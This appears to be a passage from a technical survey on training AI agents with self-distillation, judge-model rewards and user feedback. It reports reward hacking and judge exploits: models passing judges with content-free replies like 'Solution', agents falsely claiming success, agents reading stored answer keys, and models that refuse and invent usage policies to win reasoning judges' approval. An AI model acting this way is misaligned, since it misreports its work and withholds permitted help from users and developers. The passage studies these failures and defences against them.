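Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiment evaluated the model on the same problems it had trained on. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the evaluation used all of them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead kept half of the problems out of training. Across three models, SDPO raised accuracy on the training problems by 18 to 23 points but lowered it on new problems by 0.5 to 9.9 points. GRPO raised accuracy on new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points. SDPO's lead over GRPO in the original experiment therefore doesn't show that SDPO makes a model better at programming.

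SDPO training on one science subject also lowered average accuracy on other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO training raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's extra information matters, using a related method that gives the teacher a worked solution to a maths problem. They replaced the solution with one for a different problem, or removed it. They also ran the teacher with and without thinking mode, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. The student always trained with thinking mode off, and its accuracy in that setting started at 19.3%.

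| What the teacher saw | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| A solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The student improved by learning the teacher's habit of reasoning at length, and the correct solution added nothing. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) likewise found that a thinking teacher improves such a student with or without the solution.

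A teacher model that is given the answer may also teach bad habits, since it has little need to express doubt or try alternatives. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that such a teacher's feedback can weaken the search that thinking models rely on. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, call a narrowing of the model's reasoning paths the dominant failure of self-distillation in maths. The teacher can miss errors too, because finding a mistake can take reasoning, which a teacher that only scores existing text doesn't do (*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, 2026).

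### Self-distillation over many turns

Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, applied SDPO to an airline customer-service agent with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on 20 new tasks, 13 of which required changing a record, such as cancelling a booking.

| Training | All tasks | Tasks that change a record | Tasks that only need information |
|---|---|---|---|
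| Cloning (starting point) | 43.8% | 26.9% | 68.8% |
| SDPO | 31.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 41.0% | 91.7% |
| GRPO with critique-based weights | 61.7% | 44.9% | 93.8% |

The agent trained with SDPO stopped using its tools, and its average number of tool calls in a successful run fell from 2.5 to 0. Ding and colleagues suspect that the teacher favoured answering directly because it had more information than the student, though they haven't shown that this was the cause. The SDPO agent also trained for 300 steps and the GRPO agents for 120, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

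Their alternative, in the last row, uses the verifier to decide whether to reward or penalise a run, and the critique only to decide which parts matter most. A separate language model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes a step-by-step account of what made the difference. The software then compares the probabilities the agent assigns to each part of its run with and without this account, and multiplies the run's GRPO advantage by up to 2 where they change most. A wrong account can emphasise the wrong parts, but it can't turn a penalty into a reward. The gain over GRPO is small, and the two training set-ups differed in other ways too.

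Other researchers limit where self-distillation applies. According to *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), most turns in a failed run are fine or neutral, so *HINT-SD* (2026) corrects only the actions linked to the failure. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives the teacher a short diagnosis of each turn instead of the whole run, so that the teacher can't simply match later actions.

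### Coaching with human hints

Human hints have given better results with agents. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) coached a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two benchmarks, ToolQA (questions about databases and documents) and OfficeBench (office work across several applications).

In the first round, the model worked with instructions and tool descriptions in its prompt, and the researchers trained a copy to match its token probabilities without most of that text. They then looked for recurring mistakes in the copy's runs, such as failing to remove duplicates, and wrote a hint for each. A judge model found the turns where each mistake occurred. The copy wrote better actions when it saw the hint at those turns, and the researchers trained it to produce those actions without the hint. They did this twice. The method is close to DAgger, with the copy that sees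 the hints as the expert.

| Agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with all instructions in the prompt | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o, with all instructions in the prompt | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained, after round 1 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained, after round 2 | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Trained, after round 3 | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The trained agent had no task-specific instructions in its prompt. The two later rounds used only 32 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, because one hint applied to every instance of a mistake. The agent's advantage over GPT-4o on ToolQA depended on familiar question types. On types missing from training, it scored slightly below GPT-4o's 87.1%, while the untrained model with all instructions scored 74.7%. The researchers wrote the hints themselves, so other developers might need more of them.

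### Gathering lessons before training

In Dong, Ye and colleagues' *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), an agent collects lessons from many runs before any of its weights change. It plays a game whose rules it doesn't know, and after each run it adds what it has learned about the rules or good strategies to a growing list. Training then uses partial runs from other games. The model being trained writes the next move without the list, and a frozen copy that can read the list supplies the target probabilities. This training needs neither a reward nor access to the game. The improved agent then plays again and writes new lessons.

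On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5% of games at first, 18.2% with the lessons in its prompt and 21.4% after training on them. Raw records of earlier games helped less, raising the win rate to 10.9% in the prompt and 7.8% after training. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found the opposite for agents with stored memories, which did better with past runs than with lessons. Lessons may work better on Sokoban because every puzzle has the same rules, so a lesson from one game helps in all the others.

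The lessons also have to suit the model that will use them. On Frozen Lake, another grid game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 31.1% of games after training on its own lessons and 22.7% after training on a larger model's lessons. Both games are tiny (the Frozen Lake grid has nine squares), so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on office tasks or code.

### Checking whether a critique helps

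A wrong critique can push the agent away from a good action or toward a bad one. For example, a critic that saw only the passing export test would approve of the edit to format_phone. Self-written critiques are especially risky. When Yang and colleagues had actors criticise their own proposals without training them to do so, the cloned actor's average score fell from 51.7 to 34.1. People can check a sample of critiques against the full runs. Developers can also repeat the training with critiques shuffled between tasks, as Adhinarta and colleagues did with worked solutions. If the agent improves just as much, it isn't learning from the content of the critiques.

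A correct critique is of little use if the agent can't act on it. To test whether it can, a developer can take tasks the agent has failed and compare revisions made with the critique against fresh attempts made without it. Both should use the same tasks, because failed tasks are harder than average, and the same number of attempts. A 30% success rate for revisions isn't evidence that the critique helped if 35% of fresh attempts succeed.

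Hübotter and colleagues made a similar comparison on nine very hard programming problems, with up to 2,750 attempts at each. Retrying with earlier feedback in the prompt solved 35.6% of them on average, while fresh attempts solved 41.5%. Updating the weights with SDPO after each batch of attempts solved 53.2%. So feedback that doesn't help in the prompt can still be useful for training, at least when the aim is to solve the same problem.

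The agent may also learn a correction that works only for the original task. "Handle the missing number in export.py" fixes one bug, whereas "look for other callers before changing a shared function" applies to many. An overly specific lesson produces a large gain on the training tasks but little or no gain elsewhere. Developers can detect this by keeping some tasks, and some entire kinds of task, out of training and testing the agent on them without any critique. They should also report results by type of task and count tool calls.

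## Using judge models to supply labels

Most of these methods need a way to tell which runs were good. A test suite can do this for the phone-number bug, but there is no test suite for planning a trip or answering a customer's complaint. A developer who wants a program to check such work has to write new rules for every task. People can grade the runs instead, but reinforcement learning can produce tens of thousands of them, so developers often use judge models. Developers also apply judge models to data from real use, for example to turn a user's comment into a score or to filter out manipulative conversations.

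Judges can also help where rules exist but are too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official rules of five web-agent benchmarks with expert labels. The rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. In one task, the rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

### What a judge can see

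Some judges are given only the agent's final answer. This works well if the developer has a correct answer to compare it with. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, a judge with reference answers correctly assessed 92.7% of 300 answers. Without a reference, the judge has little more than the agent's own account of its work.

Other judges read the whole trajectory. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on runs by phone agents. Showing a judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. But accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with 192 very small screenshots than with 48 larger ones containing the same total number of pixels.

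A judge can also check the environment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives its judge a list of the run's database changes, so the judge can easily catch a booking that the agent reports in its closing message but never made. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a more active system, ProRe, which collects evidence by carrying out small tasks in the live environment. For the phone-number bug, such a judge could submit the sign-up form with a blank phone field.

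### Scores, comparisons, rubrics and step labels

The simplest label is a score for the whole run. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges rate answers from 0 to 9 and used the expected rating as the reward:

s = Σ x · p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the judge gives to rating x. If it gives 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8, the reward is 7.4. The fraction matters in GRPO, because eight attempts that all round to 7 would all get a weight of 0.

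A judge can instead choose the better of two runs, which is the label that DPO needs. Comparing pairs is less convenient for GRPO, since comparing every pair in a group of eight runs takes 28 judgments, while scoring each run once takes 8.

A rubric breaks the decision into smaller questions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the common formula

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the run meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. For the phone-number bug, a rubric could give weight 3 to a working export, 3 to a sign-up page that still rejects blank phone fields, and 1 to running the full test suite. The failed patch would score 3/7, or about 0.43. Judges can be very accurate on narrow questions like these. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone agents, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria.

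Step labels are even more fine-grained. The judge model in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) labels each step with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was achievable at the time, and whether the step made progress. Accurate step labels would solve the credit-assignment problem, but a run with hundreds of steps needs hundreds of labels.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) recommends scoring how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, it gets full marks for the process and fails on the outcome. Training on the outcome score alone would penalise the agent's sensible actions, but the process score does not reflect the failed purchase.

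### How accurate judges are on agent runs

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by four models, then tested 12 judges against those labels. They focused on precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, because every false acceptance puts a failed run into the training set. The highest precision was 69.8%, from a judge based on GPT-4o that accepted 83.1% of the successful runs (its recall).

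Newer judges appear to be better. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected human labels for 931 phone runs and tried six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and a simple prompt with 48 screenshots scored higher than the more elaborate methods. Human annotators agreed with each other on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences. These runs may have been easier to judge than those in *AgentRewardBench*, so newer models may not explain the whole improvement.

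Rosset and colleagues tried to reduce false acceptances in particular. Their Universal Verifier writes a rubric, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and gives the screenshots more weight than the agent's claims. They compared it with two existing judges on two sets of web runs, one of 140 and one of 106.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted (set 1 / set 2) | Successful runs rejected (set 1 / set 2) |
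|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Running the older judges on a newer model made them stricter, so they also rejected more good runs. The Universal Verifier's 8% is probably a better guide to new tasks than its 1%, because the researchers used the set behind the 1% figure during development.

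The human labels are uncertain too. When annotators of the second set read the verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Some had missed a mistake, though others may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had called successful and, using their own guidelines, counted 8 as failures.

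Hard cases remain a problem for judge models. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on computer-use runs from four platforms and found that their main error was marking incomplete tasks as complete. On its hardest runs, judges as a group did little better than chance, and those that stayed accurate cost too much to use in training.

In *iOSWorld* (2026), larger judge models agreed with people no better than smaller ones on 128 phone runs, and GPT-5.4 rejected 27 runs that people had accepted.

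### Why rare successes need a stricter judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones. The quality of the runs it keeps depends on how often the agent succeeds. For 1,000 runs:

| | A fifth succeed | A twentieth succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad runs accepted | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of accepted runs that are good | 69% | 32% |

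In general, if a share q of runs succeed and the judge accepts a share a of the good runs and b of the bad ones, then

precision = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

When few runs succeed (small q), the rate at which the judge accepts bad runs (b) matters far more than the rate at which it accepts good ones (a). If 50 of 1,000 runs succeed, a judge that accepts 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones produces a set with 45 good runs and 95 bad ones. A judge that accepts only 68% of good runs but just 1% of bad ones produces a set with 34 good runs and about 10 bad ones, which is 78% good.

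In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents that must follow set procedures, an expert judged 27 of 120 runs to be good. A judge model based on GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the expert on 88% of all runs, but only 23 of the 33 runs it accepted (70%) were good. Rejecting every run would have matched the expert 78% of the time. If the judge model's error rates stayed the same on tasks where 5% of runs succeed, only about 29% of the runs it accepted would be good.

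Benchmarks for judges can miss this problem. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' set, 53% of the runs were successful, so a judge's precision on it is a poor guide to its precision on a new agent that usually fails. Within a single training set, the runs a judge accepts are also least reliable on the hardest tasks, where good examples are scarcest.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO, using four sources of reward, and measured its success with the benchmark's own checker.

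| Reward source | Accuracy | Precision | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards did better. The last two judges were equally accurate, and the one with higher precision produced the better agent. That fits the view that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, but the evidence is weak, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when compared at the end of training rather than at their best checkpoints.

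### What sways a judge

Some judges give credit for things other than the quality of the work. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026 and found that all favoured longer answers. Emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts. An older bias, favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt, had almost disappeared.

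Confident claims are a particular problem when judging agents, because the trajectory contains the agent's own commentary. In one run described by Lù and colleagues, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim as fact. *OSReward* likewise found that verdicts depended more on the agent's text than on the screen. Training on trajectories selected by such a judge would teach agents to claim success even when they had failed.

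Judges may also prefer answers from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, each judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. Since all the judges ranked the same text, better quality can't explain the difference. This bias may not affect verdicts on whether an agent finished a task. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for it in two judges and found no leniency. The Qwen judge was somewhat harsher on failed runs by its own family of models.

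Judge models can accept responses that contain no work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this when a model they were training began to produce only short openings such as "Solution", which its judge accepted. They then tested various judges on ten responses with no content, including a single colon and "Thought process:", and gave the judges the questions and correct answers as well. Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these responses 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%.

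These are old models, and current judges may well reject the same phrases, but ordinary accuracy tests can still miss this kind of weakness. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was an unreliable defence. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The researchers had more success retraining judges with 20,000 added examples in which the response was only the first sentence of a solution and the correct verdict was "no". The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten phrases and still agreed well with people on normal answers. These results don't show that the judges would resist a different kind of trick.

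### How training finds the judge's errors

A developer usually measures a judge's accuracy on runs collected before training. But training makes the agent more likely to do whatever the judge accepts, including things it accepts by mistake.

Suppose 20% of an agent's runs succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 1% fail but end with a made-up test report, which the judge always accepts. It rejects everything else. The developer trains the agent on the accepted runs, and the agent then produces successes and made-up reports in the same proportions as in that training data. After one round, 95% of its runs succeed. In each further round, however, the ratio of made-up reports to real successes grows by about 11%, because the judge accepts every made-up report but only 90% of the successes. After 29 rounds, fewer than half of the runs succeed, but the developer sees only the judge's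 acceptance rate, which has risen to 95%.

Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured it with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. One reward model stood in for human opinion and supplied the labels used to train the others. When the researchers optimised answers against the newly trained models, the original model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

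More preference data postpones the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit for the gain in true quality in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

- σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers.
- K is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one.
- M is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
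- p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

With p = 0.01, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.5σ, and a million raise the limit only to about 4.5σ. Moving the policy much further than K = log(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit, and it gives training more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. The predicted relationship fitted experiments with small reward models well, but those experiments tested single answers, not agents.

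Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed the effect with frozen judges, whose weights stay fixed during training. Wang trained small models on school maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a half-billion-parameter model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A better judge, with 7 billion parameters, reduced the effect. Acceptance rose from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

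Wang also trained the models with correct labels as a control. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 5.4 points with these labels, but hadn't clearly improved with any judge's rewards. With correct labels, the smaller model's accuracy hardly fell but didn't clearly improve either, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judge. The wrong answers that judges accepted were usually fluent solutions with one mistake, such as an otherwise correct calculation that ended with 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

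Judges that reason before answering bring a different risk. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with chat models, training with judges that didn't reason produced the familiar rise and fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored highly even with the stronger model that had supplied the judges' training labels. These models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons. A second, stronger judge may therefore miss the same flaws as the first.

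Rubrics can also reward the wrong things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to statements that an answer should contain. After training, the rubric grader preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The new answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline in medical consultations. A judge from the same family as the training judge detected less of the decline than judges from other families did.

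The evidence for agents is mixed. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a computer-use agent by reinforcement learning with model judges. Its developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial reward hacking. They suggest this is because task completion is more concrete than text quality. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), however, a simulated robot trained with a vision model as judge earned increasing reward on an assembly task but never completed it.

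One reason for the difference may be that an agent can exploit only the errors it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge deliberately set up to accept every maths answer that lacked the required box around the result. One model began to exploit this loophole at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another produced only 5 in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. So even if a test finds no reward hacking with one agent, a different agent, or the same one trained for much longer, might still exploit the same judge.

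### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks, known as reward hacking, may also start to behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic reported this in a November 2025 study of its production training environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment. Models that learned reward hacking there also scored worse on separate tests of misconduct.

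Two remedies reduced the spread. One was to repair the environment so that cheating no longer earned reward. The other was inoculation prompting, which uses training instructions that openly allow or request the unwanted behaviour. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when told to, without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. The developer leaves those instructions out when the model is in use.

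*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to get the same protection by first training models on made-up documents meant to change their beliefs. Tests suggested that the models had accepted the new beliefs, but reward hacking still made their other behaviour worse. Inoculation prompting continued to work in these models.

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place, so the agent can still learn to cheat on the task itself. In separate experiments, Anthropic found it hard to predict which prompts would work well, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

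### Safeguards and their limits

Training can reward a run only if it passes both a check of the environment and the judge. For the coding agent, the full test suite would reject the edit to format_phone however good the closing message sounded. But strict checks also reject good runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks. The scripts had accepted no failed runs, but they had rejected successful ones (37 by one annotator's count and 35 by another's), for example because the agent had used a command instead of the menus.

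The agent must also have no access to the materials used for grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found stored results of earlier evaluations in their workspace and read the expected answers. Their runs scored 100% across six test suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

Using several judges lets a developer trade recall for precision. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six judging methods, all based on GPT-5-mini. Requiring three votes for success gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, while requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. Extra votes help less when judges make the same mistakes, and judges from one model family may share a preference for that family's work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this problem in panels. Judges from different families are safer, though some errors are common to all of them.

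Rosset and colleagues found that a model which writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit its standards to what the agent did. Writing the rubric before the model sees the run prevents this. Model-written rubrics also often include requirements that the user never stated, so people should review them. Even a good rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so the Universal Verifier separately checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the shopping basket. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out criteria during training, which makes it harder for the agent to learn to satisfy a fixed list.

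A frozen judge makes scores comparable over time, but its errors also stay fixed, so the agent can learn to exploit them. A developer can instead retrain the judge on the agent's latest runs, as the web-agent training method WebRL does with its reward model. Retraining requires new, reliable labels, and a rise in the score could then come from a change in either the agent or the judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes keeping a judge reliable through long training as an open problem.

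Developers can look for over-optimisation by having a second judge score some of the same runs. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family, using tasks unlike those in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's stay flat or fall, the agent is probably exploiting the training judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues' results show that this check can fail when the same exploit raises both judges' scores, so people still need to read some of the runs.

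In a human audit, people grade a random sample of the accepted runs without seeing the judge's verdict. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training runs for computer-use agents, did this with 100 runs. People judged 87 of them successful, so the judge's precision, the share of accepted runs that are successful, is probably between 79% and 92%. Estimating how many good runs the judge discards requires a second sample, drawn from the rejected runs.

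Developers should keep audited runs separate from those they use to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed with people 80% of the time on those directories but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Developers should also repeat the audit during training, since the agent's behaviour changes. A sample of 100 accepted runs has a 63% chance of including a trick that appears in 1% of them, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 runs.

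## Choosing signals from real use

Once people use an agent, its developer can learn from them directly. Users know what they wanted, which a judge model has to infer. But most never say whether they got it, and those who do aren't typical users.

### Six kinds of signal

Most public evidence on users' reactions comes from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted WildChat's user messages by type. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions to Meta's chatbot. The figures in the table come from these three projects.

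| Signal | How common | How fast | What else it could mean | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages (Meta) | Seconds | The user liked the tone | People with mild opinions |
| Corrections | 27% of user messages (WildChat), after 46% of prompts (SWE-chat) | Next message | The user changed the request | People who missed the mistake or gave up |
| Repeated requests | 5% of user messages (WildChat) | Next message | The user wants a second version | People who gave up |
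| Accepted or undone work | 59% of the agents' code reached a commit (SWE-chat) | Minutes to days | The user didn't check the work, or no longer needed it | People who left before saving anything |
| Returning users | Known for anyone with an account | Days to weeks | Habit, price or a lack of alternatives | Recent users |
| Later results | Known only where the developer can follow the work | Weeks to months | Somebody else's change caused the result | People whose projects are private |

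Users' corrections are probably the most useful signal for training, because they are common and often identify the fault. But many express a personal wish. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort real complaints and requests for changes, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

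Users' acceptance of an agent's work doesn't show that the work is good. When the agent wrote nearly all the code in a session, 65.0% of its output reached a commit, compared with 55.9% when the user wrote some of the code too. But a security scanner found that commits from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced more vulnerabilities, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that users may keep more of an agent's code because they looked at it less closely.

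Their data also leaves out sessions that users abandoned before committing anything. A judge model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and were rated zero, the average would be 58.6.

Later results can reveal faults that a user missed, but they are hard to measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 software projects. Developers appeared to modify code by the agent Devin sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects. Only 3 still showed this after the researchers accounted for how often lines in the same project change together. A modification may also add a feature rather than fix a fault.

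### Why most reactions are missing

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. In a hand-checked sample, 86% of the messages without explicit feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

Jin and colleagues counted more feedback in the same collection. Excluding the opening message of each conversation, about 36% of the messages they studied were new attempts that included some feedback. This category includes messages in which users add a detail or refine the request, so the two results depend on what each study counted as feedback. Both studies found very little praise.

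Users often say nothing when an answer fails, so their silence doesn't mean that the answer was good. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no sign of a problem. Many of these users sent only one message, but even in longer conversations, users didn't visibly react to half of the failures. When newer models answered a sample of the same requests, they failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible in this sense.

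Some users don't notice an agent's mistakes, and others notice them but can't explain them well. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identified four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Interfaces designed around these barriers helped users give better feedback, so a developer can improve the data before training by changing the interface.

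Ratings can also mislead because unhappy users are often more likely to leave them. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 8 good ones and 20 bad ones get a rating, so only 29% of the ratings are positive. An agent with only 29% good answers would get the same result if users rated good and bad answers equally often, so ratings alone can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

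Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to correct for this by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. This helps if users rate some topics more often than others, but not if unhappy users within a topic are more likely to respond. In simulations, the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The best correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed rough outside estimates of how often users respond. Without those estimates, the corrected figures were wrong by 22 to 33 points. A developer could get better estimates by asking a random sample of users for a rating.

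Clicks and copies have no clear negative version. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as

Y = Y* · T

where Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if this is a situation in which the user would copy an answer they liked. Suppose users like 80% of answers both to factual questions and in casual chat, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual ones. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%. If a developer labels every uncopied answer as bad, two thirds of the "bad" factual answers will be ones that users liked, and casual answers will look ten times worse than factual ones.

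Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate Y* and another to estimate T, so an answer that wasn't copied can count as partly good. The correction is exact only if both estimates are right. The researchers tested it on simulated copies.

### What users praise and complain about

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test models. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request it could have refused. In LMSYS, many of the requests were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. But in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written, so praise sometimes follows good work on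 a demanding task. Rewarding every praised response would teach a model both to do such work and to answer improper requests, and could also encourage flattery.

Complaints can be misleading in the same way, because users complain about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model that predicts how satisfied a user will be. They used a language model to look for complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the 186,000 examples in the final dataset.

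Those few labels greatly improved results on one safety test. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of cases, compared with 28.5% without them. However, accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Developers therefore need to check the effect of such labels on both harmful and harmless requests.

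### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from what a complaint says than from the fact that somebody complained. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that drew complaints, either with the complaint in its prompt or from scratch, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to copy the results. The table shows how the models scored after training on WildChat, both on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

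| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
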